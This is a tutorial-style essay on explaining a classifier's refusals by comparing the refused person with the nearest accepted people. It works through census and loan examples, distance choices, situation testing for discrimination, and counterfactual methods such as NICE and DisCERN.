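# Explaining a classifier's refusal by comparing the person with similar people who were accepted

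## The question and a worked example of six people

A classifier is a formula or computer program that sorts cases into classes. A binary classifier has two classes, and when the cases are people, these often amount to yes and no, as when a bank grants or refuses a loan, or an employer decides whether to invite an applicant. People who are refused usually want to know why. One way to find out is to look for very similar people who were accepted and ask what is different about them. Philosophers have long studied questions of this form, lawyers use a version of the comparison as evidence of discrimination, and since at least 2011 computer scientists have built algorithms that make this comparison on tables of records.

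In such a table each row is a person and each column is an attribute, such as education or age. A person is represented as a list of attribute-value pairs, such as (education, Bachelors) and (race, Black). The negative decision, or refusal, is whichever output denies the person a benefit or imposes a burden. The mathematics doesn't determine which output that is. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Identifying Reasons for Bias*, used one dataset where the classifier predicts whether a bank's customer has subscribed to a term deposit (savings locked away for a fixed period). They found it unclear which answer was the good one, and chose to treat *not* subscribing as the positive result.

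The queried person is the person whose refusal needs explaining. Their neighbours are the *k* people in the records closest to them. The analyst chooses *k* and a measure of distance. The simplest measure is the number of attributes on which two people differ. An unlike neighbour is one who received the opposite decision, here an acceptance. A difference attribute is any attribute on which the queried person and a neighbour have different values. If every neighbour was also refused, there is no nearby contrast to explain.

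### Why me and not them?

A refusal has many causes, including the bank's cut-off, the applicant's salary and the fact that the applicant applied at all. *Making a Difference*, by the philosopher Peter Lipton, offers a way to choose among them. Many why-questions, according to Lipton, have the form "why this rather than that?", and a cause that answers the question for one alternative may not answer it for another. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, that explains why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a paralysis that syphilis can bring on. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it doesn't explain why he got it and Jones didn't. In the same way, a low salary may have contributed to a loan refusal, but it can't explain why the bank turned down this applicant and accepted a neighbour on the same salary.

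Lipton connects this with the method of difference, John Stuart Mill's account of the controlled experiment. If two cases share every possible cause except one, and the effect occurs only where that one is present, then it is a cause of the effect. Lipton observes that real cases seldom differ in only one cause, and he leaves open what to do when there are several differences, some of which may have opposite effects. People in a loan file nearly always differ in several ways.

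The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which applies philosophy and psychology to computer-made explanations, calls the refused person's question an "O-contrast", a contrast between objects that asks why *a* has property P while *b* has property Q. *Why this and not that?* (2025) turns the question into a problem in formal logic, using the example of two people with similar backgrounds and different credit ratings. The similarity matters because, according to Lipton, a contrast is sensible only if the two cases have largely the same history, so that their differences stand out.

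Many ordinary explanations skip that condition. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reproduces a loan refusal written by a language model. The refusal states that the applicant's 48-month term is far longer than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants, and that the 5,096 Deutschmarks requested is nearly double their average. Both comparisons may be true, but the average approved applicant wanted a much smaller, shorter loan and may have had little else in common with this one. The refusal leaves out what happened to people who also wanted about 5,000 marks over four years. Some of them may have been approved, and those are the people to compare the applicant with.

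Lipton also argues that when people ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, they often want to know what would have been different about Smith had he stayed well. Nobody can observe that version of Smith, so Jones stands in for him. In the same way, an accepted neighbour stands in for a version of the refused applicant who was accepted. The usefulness of the comparison depends on how closely the neighbour resembles that version of the applicant.

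### Six people from a census file

Waller and colleagues' method arranges the differences as a graph of arguments that attack one another. They illustrate it with a table small enough to check by eye, which gives the type of employer, level of education and race of one queried person and five neighbours (*k* = 5). "Local-gov" means local government, and "HS-grad" means that the person's education stopped at high school.

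| Person | Employer | Education | Race | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queried person | Local-gov | Bachelors | Black | − |
| e1 | Private | Bachelors | White | + |
| e2 | Local-gov | HS-grad | White | + |
| e3 | Local-gov | Bachelors | White | + |
| e4 | Private | Masters | White | + |
| e5 | Local-gov | Masters | White | + |

All five neighbours got a plus, so all five are unlike neighbours. Working for local government can't be enough on its own to cause a refusal, because three of the accepted people (e2, e3 and e5) work there too. A bachelor's degree doesn't look like the reason either, since e1 and e3 have the same degree. Too little education also seems unlikely, because e2 has less than the queried person and still got a plus. Even the combination of a local government job and a bachelor's degree doesn't seem to explain the minus, since e3 has both.

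Race is the only attribute in the table on which the queried person differs from all five accepted neighbours. Three of them differ in education and two in employer. For most readers, the most convincing neighbour is probably e3, who matches the queried person on everything in the table except race.

A plus means only that a classifier predicts an income above $50,000 a year. The six people come from a data set called Adult. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted it from the US census database and donated it to a public repository in 1996 so that researchers could test learning algorithms on it. None of the six people applied for anything, so the example involves a refusal only if we imagine a lender who approves everyone with a plus and turns away everyone else.

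The $50,000 cut-off is also oddly high. *Retiring Adult* (2021) reports that the median US income in 1994 was $26,000, and that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall and the 88th for Black people. Most people in this file therefore get a minus, and Black people get one more often than white people. After cleaning the data, Waller and colleagues found recorded incomes below the cut-off for 74% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. A classifier trained on these records can learn this racial difference before anyone uses it to make a decision.

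### Three questions about one refusal

Concluding directly from the table that the classifier discriminated conflates three questions: which attributes distinguish this person from the accepted neighbours, which attributes the classifier used, and whether the decision was unfair.

The table is enough to answer the question about separation. Race separates the queried person from five neighbours, education from three, and employer from two. Readers can confirm this by counting, without knowing how the classifier works.

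It is harder to establish which columns the classifier used. If it had only these three and always returned the same output for the same input, e3 proves that it used race, because e3 and the queried person have the same employer and education but different outputs. (Even then, the minus might depend on race together with the degree or the employer. The table has no second Black person, so it can't show what would have happened to a Black applicant with a master's.) But Adult has other columns, including sex and age. If e3 is a man of fifty and the queried person a woman of twenty-five, the plus may have come from those columns, and the classifier may not have used race at all.

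An explanation can make an attribute look important even when the model doesn't use it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict death within five years from four attributes, leaving out body mass index. They then used two methods to divide the credit for its predictions among the attributes. One method gave body mass index no credit, while the other gave it some because it is correlated with attributes the model did use. They call the first kind of explanation true to the model and the second true to the data, and they think both are useful.

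For a refused borrower, they prefer the explanation that is true to the model, and they tested this on records from LendingClub, a lending website. They ranked each applicant's attributes by importance in both ways, then went down each list, replacing the applicant's values with the average ones for up to ten attributes. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking that was true to the model, because changing an attribute the model doesn't use has no effect on its prediction, even if that attribute is strongly correlated with default in the data.

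Counting can't settle whether the decision was unfair, because that judgement needs a standard from outside the table. The standard usually starts from a list of protected attributes, which are characteristics on which law or ethics forbids unequal treatment. Race is one, and the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026), which advises 46 governments on equality and artificial intelligence, lists more than a dozen others, including sex, age, disability and marital status, but not education. If the table had pointed to education, the queried person might have had a complaint about the lender's judgement, but probably not one about discrimination, at least not yet.

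The answer is "not yet" because education might be a proxy attribute, which looks neutral but carries information about a protected attribute. Postcode is the standard example. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes a bank whose system uses postcode in deciding on loans. Where people of different racial origin live in different neighbourhoods, the system can disadvantage one group even though it has no column for race, so its decisions may be unfair. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) gives an example that is harder to spot. A man called Yahya gets a good credit rating. The explanation never mentions gender, but among real people it holds only for men.

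Legal systems disagree about when using a proxy counts as discrimination. For the Council of Europe, discrimination by proxy can rest on any seemingly neutral information that is "related to or correlated with a protected characteristic". The official commentary on the US credit discrimination rules, as the consumer-law organisation NCLC quotes its 2026 text, covers neutral criteria only where someone designed or applied them as proxies with the intention of favouring or disfavouring people on protected grounds. The same classifier and the same six people could therefore support a discrimination case in Strasbourg but not in Washington.

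### What the investigator has to have

An investigator can make the simplest comparisons, finding neighbours and counting differences, with only a file of past decisions that lists each person's attributes and output. Situation testing, which compares the decisions on similar people inside and outside a protected group, can also use this file if it includes the protected attribute. The method of Waller and colleagues needs the classifier's output for the queried person and each neighbour. It doesn't need the true incomes, the training algorithm or a list of protected attributes.

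To find out which attributes the classifier used, an investigator generally needs permission to run it on inputs of their choosing. They could resubmit the queried person's full record with only "Black" changed to "White". If the output flips, the classifier used race. The usual methods of dividing credit among attributes also need this access, because they run the classifier on many partly altered records. According to *ExplainerPFN* (2026), someone who has only data and predictions can get an explanation that is true to the data, but not one that is true to the model.

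Changing a single cell is also a problem because it assumes that a person of another race or sex would have had the same job, degree and salary. In an example from *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025), a bank refuses a woman who has a salary of 35,000 and 7,048 in her account. If being a woman has lowered her salary, a man who also earns 35,000 is not the right person to compare her with. Their method calculates the salary and balance she would have had as a man, 50,796 and 13,852, and looks for that man's neighbours. This requires the decision records, the classifier and a structural causal model, which is a set of equations for how each attribute depends on its causes and a noise term. Banks do not have these equations, and Alvarez and Ruggieri say there is no ground truth for them. They treat the equations as a view of the problem that experts and the people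 affected have to agree on.

Refused applicants typically have none of this, just their own row of the table and whatever the letter says. Organisations with more resources don't always do much better. Xenidis (2025) reports in *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* that French campaigners made a freedom of information request about the system that scores recipients of family benefits for risk, and the agency released the code of former models and a redacted list of variables. Investigators can use old code to query the old classifier, but they may learn little about the one now in use. The Council of Europe has asked its members to consider giving equality bodies, the public offices that help victims of discrimination, a right to obtain information about AI systems and to test them.

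## Who counts as a similar person

To compare a refused person with similar people who were accepted, someone must first choose how to measure similarity. Different distance measures pick different accepted people from the same file, and those people can suggest different reasons for the refusal.

### Treating similar people similarly

The principle that like cases deserve like treatment is as old as Aristotle. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned it into a formula, and their condition is now known as individual fairness. They allow the classifier *M* to be random, so that it gives each person *x* a probability of a yes and a probability of a no, written *M*(*x*). For every pair of people *x* and *y*, it has to satisfy

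*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

The right-hand side is the distance between the two people. The left-hand side measures how far apart their chances are. When the only outcomes are yes and no, it can be the difference between their chances of a yes. If a lender approves one applicant with probability 0.80 and another with probability 0.65, the gap of 0.15 is acceptable if the applicants are 0.2 apart, but not if they are 0.1 apart.

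Most lenders don't decide at random, so the same person always gets the same answer. The left-hand side is then either 0 or 1, and any two people less than 1 apart must get the same decision. A sharp cut-off will usually break this rule, because some nearly identical applicants will fall on opposite sides of it. Randomness lets the chance of approval fall gradually instead.

The formula doesn't define how similar two people are, and whether a classifier passes depends on that definition. If every two people are at distance 1, any classifier passes, but if they are all at distance 0, a lender passes only by giving every applicant the same chance of acceptance. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want it to be public, specific to the task and open to revision, and they imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights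 organisation proposing it. A discrimination complaint needs comparisons between people from different groups. Dwork and colleagues think these comparisons may take human insight, though machine learning could help to measure distances within a group.

*What's fair about individual fairness* raises the more basic objection that someone has to judge which attributes are fair to consider before calculating any distance, so the formula can't replace that moral judgement. Surveying more people about who is similar to whom doesn't help if they share the same bias.

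### Two distances worked out by hand

Counting the attributes on which two people differ gives the Hamming distance. It works well for categories such as type of employer, but it treats the difference between ages 25 and 26 like the difference between 25 and 50. A mixed distance, usually named after the statistician John Gower, handles numbers more gently:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₚ) / *p*

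Here *p* is the number of attributes. For a categorical attribute, δ is 0 if the two people match and 1 if they don't. For a numerical attribute, δ is the gap between their values divided by the attribute's range (its largest value in the file minus its smallest).

Suppose that the queried person from the census table is a woman of 25, that e3, the accepted neighbour with the same employer and education, is a man of 50, and that ages in the file run from 17 to 90.

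| Attribute | Queried person | e3 | Hamming | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Local-gov | Local-gov | 0 | 0 |
| Education | Bachelors | Bachelors | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Black | White | 1 | 1 |
| Sex | Woman | Man | 1 | 1 |
| Age | 25 | 50 | 1 | 25/73 = 0.34 |
| **Distance** | | | **3** | **2.34/5 = 0.47** |

If e3 were 26, the Hamming distance would still be 3, but the mixed distance would fall to 0.40.

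Analysts who count mismatches often sort numbers into bands first, so the result depends on where the bands begin. With bands of 10,000, loans of 19,900 and 20,100 count as different, while loans of 20,100 and 29,900 count as the same. Dividing the gap between two values by the range avoids this, but one extreme value can widen the range so much that ordinary gaps count for little. If capital gains in a file run from 0 to 100,000, the gap between a gain of 5,000 and none counts as 0.05, a twentieth as much as a difference in employer type.

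### Which attributes count

A toy example in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) shows how much the choice of columns affects who counts as similar. Only Applicant 1 is refused.

| Applicant | Decision | Loan amount | Ever defaulted? | Postcode | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refused | 20,000 to 30,000 | Yes | 1234AZ | Black |
| 2 | Approved | 20,000 to 30,000 | No | 1234AZ | Black |
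| 3 | Approved | 20,000 to 30,000 | No | 4567BY | White |
| 4 | Approved | 10,000 to 20,000 | Yes | 4567BY | White |

If all four attributes count, the nearest accepted person is applicant 2, a Black applicant who never defaulted, at Hamming distance 1 from applicant 1. Both white applicants are at distance 3. Comparing applicant 1 with applicant 2 makes the default look like the reason for the refusal. If race and postcode don't count, all three accepted applicants are at distance 1. One of them is a white applicant who defaulted and still got a loan, though a smaller one.

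Lenders describes a 2011 algorithm for situation testing by Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, which measures the distance between people using only attributes that the law allows the decision-maker to consider. This excludes race but leaves open whether to include postcode. Lenders explains that a postcode may reflect an applicant's finances, which a lender can fairly consider, or it may be a proxy for race.

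Including a protected attribute such as race in the distance pushes people of another race further away, so more of the neighbours share the queried person's race, and race can't be a difference attribute between two people who share it. An analyst can leave race out of the distance and compare it after finding the neighbours to see whether it mattered, but this requires a list of protected attributes. The method of Waller and colleagues doesn't use such a list, so it has to treat race like any other column.

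### How much each attribute counts

Applicant 1's three-way tie disappears as soon as one attribute counts for more than another. If credit history counts double, applicant 4 is the nearest, and the refusal starts to look suspicious because applicant 4 is white and got a loan despite a default. If the lender's decisions stay the same but the amount counts double instead, applicants 2 and 3 are the nearest. Neither has ever defaulted, so the refusal looks like ordinary caution.

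Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, base the weights on causal effects. They start from a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of which attributes affect which, with the probabilities involved. As Lenders explains the method, only attributes with a direct effect on the decision count towards the distance. For each of these, the analyst replaces one person's value with the other's and calculates how much the probability of a positive decision changes. The bigger the change, the more a difference on that attribute counts.

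The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the network. Lenders notes that experts can't always supply one, and that algorithms that learn networks from data don't always give stable results. Since an attribute without a direct arrow to the decision is ignored completely, one missing arrow can change who counts as a neighbour.

Lenders and Calders (2021), in *Learning a Fair Distance Function for Situation Testing*, therefore learn the weights from the decisions themselves. Their distance is a weighted version of the familiar straight-line distance:

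*d*(*x*, *y*) = √( *w*₁(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + … + *w*ₚ(*x*ₚ − *y*ₚ)² )

One method searches for weights that put people with the same decision close together and people with different decisions far apart. It makes these comparisons separately within the protected group and among everyone else.

Separating people into groups is meant to deal with proxies. Suppose a lender favours men and ignores height. Across all applicants, accepted people are taller on average than refused people, so height seems relevant. But among the men alone, accepted and refused applicants are about equally tall, and the same is true among the women.

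For any attribute, let *S* be the average squared gap between people with the same decision and *B* the average squared gap between people with different decisions, both calculated within each group and summed over the two groups. Lenders and Calders' formula implies that the best weight is (*B* − *S*)/2λ, or zero if *B* is no bigger than *S*, where the constant λ penalizes large weights. For height, *B* and *S* are equal, so its weight is zero. Lenders proves this for every attribute that is related to the decision only through the protected attribute.

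Many proxies don't meet that condition. If richer people of every race live in certain postcodes and the lender favours those postcodes, postcode keeps some weight even though it also carries information about race.

Lenders compared the three approaches on people from Adult, the census file behind the six-person table. One of them was a 44-year-old government employee with a doctorate who worked 38 hours a week. The ten nearest neighbours depended heavily on the distance:

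| | This person | Equal weights | Causal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours with the same education | Doctorate | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Neighbours with the same type of employer | Government | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average weekly hours of the neighbours | 38 | 42.6 | 55.9 | 41.6 |

The causal network had no direct arrow from working hours to income, so the causal distance ignored hours and found neighbours who worked 18 more hours a week on average. With equal weights, the neighbours all matched on employer, but four of them didn't have a doctorate.

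For a divorced person with a capital gain of 5,455, a search with equal weights found ten divorced neighbours, but their average gain was only 1,956. With learned weights, the neighbours' average gain was 5,092, but only three were divorced. Lenders prefers the learned weights because they give priority to the attributes most closely related to income. She admits that their performance is harder to judge on real data, where nobody knows who was discriminated against. The clearest evidence for them comes from simulated data, where their advantage was greatest when the dataset contained several irrelevant attributes.

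Another problem with learning similarity from past decisions is that the weights reflect what decision-makers rewarded, which may not be what they should have rewarded. The six most important attributes that Lenders found in the Adult dataset include age and being married, both of which are on the Council of Europe's list of protected characteristics. An investigator who uses these weights to look for sex discrimination accepts age and marriage as good reasons for treating people differently.

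### Adjusting for the differences that remain

Even the nearest men and women may differ in ways that matter. Statisticians often address this with the propensity score, *e*, the estimated probability that someone with given attributes belongs to the protected group. If that group is women, a man who works part-time in an office job held mostly by women might have a score of 0.8.

*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) describes a simple method that sorts people into five ranges of these scores and compares decisions within each range. People in the same range may have little in common, though, because two people can have the same score for entirely different reasons, one because of their occupation and the other because of their hours.

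In *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016) find a person's 15 nearest neighbours using an ordinary distance that leaves out the protected attribute. They use propensity scores to weight these neighbours rather than to match people. Each neighbour outside the protected group gets a weight of *e*/(1 − *e*), where *e* is the estimated probability that someone with that neighbour's other attributes belongs to the protected group. If the protected group is women, men whose other attributes are more typical of women therefore count for more.

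In one example, a woman is refused. Her neighbours are seven women, four of whom were also refused, and eight men, three of whom were refused. The difference in refusal rates is 4/7 − 3/8 = 0.196. If the five accepted men have a score of 0.8 and the three refused men a score of 0.5, each accepted man gets a weight of 4 and each refused man a weight of 1. The men's refusal rate then falls to 3/23, and the difference grows to 0.441. If the accepted men had a score of 0 instead, they would drop out of the comparison. The difference would then be 4/7 − 3/3 = −0.429, and the men would appear to be treated worse.

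The same 15 people can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on an estimated score. Qureshi and colleagues estimate it from attributes related to both group membership and the decision, and want a domain expert to make the final choice of attributes. In the Adult dataset, they used marital status, age, occupation and weekly hours. They left out "relationship", which includes the values husband and wife, because it reveals a person's sex.

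Weighting generally reduced the measured discrimination against women in Adult. In a second dataset, on crime in 1,994 communities, it increased the measured discrimination against communities with a Black majority. In Adult, however, if women work shorter hours because employers won't give them longer ones, a measurement adjusted for hours leaves out part of the unfairness the investigator is looking for.

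### How many neighbours, and what to do about ties

With *k* = 1, the whole explanation depends on one person, who may have been accepted by mistake. With a very large *k*, many of the neighbours have little in common with the queried person. The choice of *k* can also change which attributes appear as reasons.

Lenders suggests choosing *k*, the number of neighbours, by testing it on people outside the protected group. The analyst predicts each person's decision from their neighbours in the same group, tries 10, 20, 30 and 40, and keeps the number that predicts best. This assumes that the decisions in that group were fair. Iritie and Lenders (2024) point out in *From Laws to Algorithms* that some of these people may have benefited from favouritism.

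Iritie and Lenders also object to fixing *k* at all, because someone with an unusual combination of attributes still gets *k* neighbours, however distant they are. They propose setting a maximum distance and using everyone within it. The limit is the third quartile of the distances between each person and their nearest neighbour, plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. If the first and third quartiles are 0.04 and 0.10, for example, the limit is 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.06 = 0.19. Someone with no neighbour from the other group within the limit gets no score. This is less misleading than comparing them with very different people, but the most unusual applicants may get no answer.

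A maximum distance also helps with ties, because it includes or excludes all equally close people together. Files with few attributes often contain several people with identical records, sometimes with different decisions. If 12 people are equally close and *k* is 10, two of them must be left out, and the result depends on whether those two were accepted or refused. Qureshi and colleagues break ties by record number, which makes the result reproducible, but sorting the file differently could produce a different explanation.

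### A town where everyone is treated consistently

Neighbours can also be used to give a whole classifier a score. The consistency measure, which Žliobaitė credits to Zemel and colleagues, checks how often people receive the same decision as their neighbours:

*C* = 1 − (1/*kN*) Σᵢ Σⱼ |*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|

Here *N* is the number of people, *y* is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, *i* runs over everyone in the file, and *j* runs over the *k* nearest neighbours of *i*. A score of 1 means that each person's decision matches those of all *k* neighbours. The score seems to test directly whether similar people get similar treatment.

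Žliobaitė gives an example of how badly consistency can fail. All the white residents of a town live in one neighbourhood and all the non-white residents live in another. A lender looks only at where applicants live, accepting everyone from the white neighbourhood and refusing everyone from the other. The distance between applicants also depends only on location, so everyone's nearest neighbours live in the same part of town and get the same decision. Every term in the sum is therefore zero and consistency is perfect, even though the two groups' approval rates differ by 100 percentage points, the largest possible difference.

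Increasing the number of neighbours, *k*, doesn't help much. If 100 people live on each side, nobody has a neighbour from the other side until *k* reaches 100. Even comparing everyone with all 199 other residents only lowers consistency to 1 − 100/199, or about 0.5.

The lender also passes what Žliobaitė calls the twin test, which requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute get the same prediction. Changing an applicant's race on the form would make no difference, because the lender never looks at it. An explanation based on neighbours wouldn't reveal discrimination either, because the refused applicants' neighbours in this town are all like them.

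The problem comes from letting location decide who is similar. Situation testing partly avoids this by searching for neighbours in each group separately, so a refused applicant is compared with the nearest white residents even if they live across town. Lenders and Calders' weights would also help in a more realistic version of the town, where applicants have incomes and credit histories and the lender accepts some people and refuses others on both sides. Everyone in a racial group still lives in the same place, so location gets a weight of zero, and a refused applicant's neighbours can include people across town with the same income and credit history.

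## Reasons from the single nearest accepted person

The simplest explanation of a refusal compares the refused person with the closest accepted person, who is their nearest unlike neighbour. In general, the nearest unlike neighbour of a person *x* is the person *x*′ with the smallest distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) among everyone in the records who received the opposite decision, where *d* is a distance chosen by the analyst. The attributes on which the two people differ are the candidate reasons for the refusal.

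In the six-person census table, the nearest unlike neighbour is e3, at Hamming distance 1. The only difference attribute is race. The other accepted people differ from the queried person on two or three attributes.

### Most lists are too long

Few real neighbours match as closely as e3. In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth (2020) compared every pair of cases with different outcomes in 20 commonly used datasets. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed on only one or two attributes. One dataset had 653 credit card applicants with 15 attributes each, and 99.9% of its roughly 105,700 such pairs differed on more than four attributes.

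These figures overstate the problem because they cover all pairs, rather than only each person's nearest one, and count incomes of 30,000 and 30,001 as different. Keane and Smyth also counted how many cases had at least one partner with the opposite outcome and no more than two differences, treating numbers within 1% or 2% of each other as equal. Across five datasets, about 11% of cases had such a partner, and explanations for the other 89% would have to list more than two differences.

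An example from the blood alcohol data shows the problem with long lists of differences. An 80 kg man drinks six units in an hour on an empty stomach and is over the driving limit. A second man differs only in taking an hour and a half, and he is under the limit, so the time looks decisive. A woman of the same weight is also under the limit, but she had eaten, and she drank 6.5 units over three hours. She differs from the first man in sex, food, time and amount drunk, and the two records don't show which of these mattered. The extra half unit would actually have raised her blood alcohol.

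Keane and Smyth call a comparison good if the two people differ in at most two features. They base this limit on experiments in which people learned unfamiliar categories more easily when the items differed in a single feature. They acknowledge that nobody had tested the limit on explanations of computer decisions.

To shorten a list, an investigator has to run the classifier on altered copies of the queried person's record. Researchers call an altered record that gets the opposite output a counterfactual explanation, or counterfactual. The three methods below each build one by copying values from real people.

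### Borrowing the differences from another pair

Keane and Smyth first collect every pair of people in the file who received opposite decisions and differ on at most two attributes, and call each pair an explanation case. If a refused applicant can't be paired with an accepted person in this way, the method finds the explanation case whose refused member is most similar to her. If that pair differs only in savings and loan length, for example, the method copies only those two values from the accepted member into her record and runs the classifier. If the output is still a refusal, it tries the savings and loan length of other accepted people, starting with those most similar to her, until one combination gets her accepted or there is nobody left to try.

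On the five datasets, reusing a pair raised the share of cases with a good counterfactual from 11% to just over 40%, and trying other people's values raised it to just under 94%. On a dataset of 6,400 wines, the share rose from 6% to almost 90%. In a follow-up on ten datasets, Smyth and Keane (2021), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, borrowed from many nearby pairs instead of one. This nearly doubled the share of cases they could explain, and the best counterfactuals were about three times closer to the case, relative to the distance within the borrowed pair.

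The method is less convincing for finding out why someone was refused. It chooses which attributes to test based on two other people, so it never tests race if those two are the same race. And if the classifier reverses its output only when three attributes change, the method can't find the right answer because it changes at most two.

### Copying values until the output flips

Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, go back to the queried person's own nearest unlike neighbour. They measure distance much as Gower's formula does and then work as follows:

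1. Find the nearest unlike neighbour *n*, considering only people whom the classifier got right.
2. List the attributes on which *n* differs from the queried person, and make a working copy of the queried person's record.
3. For each attribute on the list, copy *n*'s value into a trial version of the working copy and run the classifier on it.
4. Keep the trial version with the highest reward as the new working copy, and cross its attribute off the list.
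5. If the output is now an acceptance, stop and report the attributes copied so far. Otherwise go back to step 3.

The procedure always finds an answer, because copying every differing value makes the record identical to *n*'s, which the classifier accepts. With *m* differences, it needs at most *m* + (*m* − 1) + … + 1 trial records, or 15 for five differences.

The reward depends on what the user wants. For a short list, it is the rise in the classifier's score for acceptance. To keep the counterfactual close to the queried person, NICE divides that rise by the distance the copy adds. A third version favours realistic records. It multiplies the rise in score by the fall in the error of an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce typical records and does badly on strange ones. (This product has an odd property. If a copy lowers the score and makes the record stranger, both factors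 are negative and the reward is positive.)

Suppose an applicant differs from the neighbour in employer, savings and loan length, and the classifier accepts anyone with a score above zero. The short-list version might produce these scores:

| Values copied from the neighbour | Score | Tested by NICE? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | Start |
| Employer | −0.20 | Round 1, kept |
| Savings | −0.30 | Round 1 |
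| Loan length | −0.30 | Round 1 |
| Employer and savings | −0.05 | Round 2, kept |
| Employer and loan length | −0.10 | Round 2 |
| All three | +0.30 | Round 3, accepted |
| Savings and loan length | +0.20 | Never |

NICE reports all three attributes, although savings and loan length would have been enough. It copied employer in the first round because that raised the score more than any other single copy, and it never undoes a copy. When this version reports one or two attributes, no shorter list exists for that neighbour, because any single copy that was enough for acceptance would have been chosen in the first round. Longer lists may include unnecessary attributes. An investigator can find some of them by undoing each copy in turn and checking whether the record is still accepted.

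Brughmans and colleagues tested four versions of NICE against six other methods on 40 datasets, including Adult. They trained a neural network and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) on each dataset and had each of the ten methods explain 200 cases per classifier, for 160,000 explanations in all. NICE found a counterfactual every time. The team's implementation of Keane and Smyth's method found one for 63% of cases with the neural networks and 48% with the random forests, below the 94% that Keane and Smyth reported. Part of the gap may come from the datasets, because some of Keane and Smyth's had many classes and a change to any other class counted as a success.

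Brughmans and colleagues ranked the ten methods by how few attributes they changed. The short-list version of NICE had an average rank of 1.42 for the neural networks and 1.31 for the random forests, while Keane and Smyth's method averaged 4.39 and 5.10. A method got the worst rank whenever it found no explanation, so these averages also reflect failures. The short-list version took about 15 milliseconds per explanation with a neural network and just over half a second with a random forest.

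Shortening the list makes the counterfactual less likely to work on a different model. Brughmans and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals for the neural network also worked on the random forest trained on the same data. The unaltered neighbour did in 94% of cases, but the shortened version did in only 68%. This matters more to an applicant who plans to reapply next year, when the bank may have a new model, than to an investigator who wants to know how one classifier reached a particular decision.

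Requiring the classifier to have classified the neighbour correctly can also cause problems. In hiring data, the "correct" answer may be a manager's past decision. If managers used to reject some kinds of applicant and the classifier accepts a few of them, those acceptances count as errors, so these applicants can't serve as neighbours.

*DisCERN* (Wiratunga, Wijekoon and colleagues, 2021) replaces the rounds of trial and error with a fixed order. It uses LIME or SHAP, two popular methods that weight each attribute by its contribution to a prediction, and copies the neighbour's values one at a time, starting with the attribute with the largest weight, until the output flips. The weights can come from the prediction for either the queried person or the neighbour. In the example above, the order savings, loan length, employer would give the correct two-item list, while any order that starts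 with employer would give all three.

The table shows the average number of values DisCERN copied in three of the five datasets, all with random forests. The SHAP weights here are the neighbour's.

| Dataset | Attributes | Random order | LIME, queried person | SHAP, neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub loans from 2015 | 77 | 21.91 | 6.93 | 5.51 |
| Credit card applications | 15 | 3.18 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
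| Adult | 15 | 2.92 | 2.59 | 2.68 |

The order in which attributes are copied matters a great deal with 77 attributes but very little in Adult, where a random order works almost as well. On the LendingClub loans, a rival method called DiCE, which searches for new values instead of copying them, needed only 2.59 changes. But those changes were much larger, and in total they moved applicants about five times as far as DisCERN did with the neighbour's SHAP weights.

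### If e3 were missing

With e3 in the table, the reason cannot be shortened. If e3 is removed, e1, e2 and e5 tie as the nearest unlike neighbour. The queried person differs from e1 in employer and race, and from e2 and e5 in education and race.

Take e1, who works for a private employer and is white. The records alone can't show whether the employer, the race or the combination made the difference. Race appears on all three lists, which is suggestive, but each time it comes with something else. An investigator who can run the classifier needs two altered records to separate the attributes of e1. One is a Black person with a bachelor's degree and a private employer. The other is a white person with a bachelor's degree who works for local government, which is exactly the missing e3. There are four possible results:

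| Only employer changed | Only race changed | What the classifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| − | + | A change of race |
| + | − | A change of employer |
| + | + | Either change |
| − | − | Both changes together |

If the classifier uses only these three columns, the second record gets a plus because e3 did. That rules out the second and fourth rows but not the third, so the investigator still has to test the Black applicant with a private employer to find out whether changing the employer would also have been enough. The investigator can use the same white local government worker to test race for e2 and e5, so two more records, a Black local government worker with a high school education and one with a master's, complete the comparison with all three.

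### Changes that suffice and changes that are necessary

The four rows depend on two tests. A change is sufficient if copying that one value from the neighbour's record into the queried person's record reverses the refusal. To test whether the change is necessary relative to that neighbour, the investigator starts from the neighbour's record and puts back the queried person's value, so that every change except that one has been made. The change is necessary if the classifier still refuses.

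When only race matters, the change of race passes the tests for both necessity and sufficiency, and the change of employer fails both. In the other cases the tests disagree. If employer and race have to change together, each change is necessary but not sufficient. An investigator who only swaps "Black" for "White" sees the refusal stand and may wrongly conclude that race played no part. If either change alone would reverse the refusal, each is sufficient but not necessary. An investigator who starts from e1 and changes "White" back to "Black" then sees the acceptance stand and may draw the same wrong conclusion.

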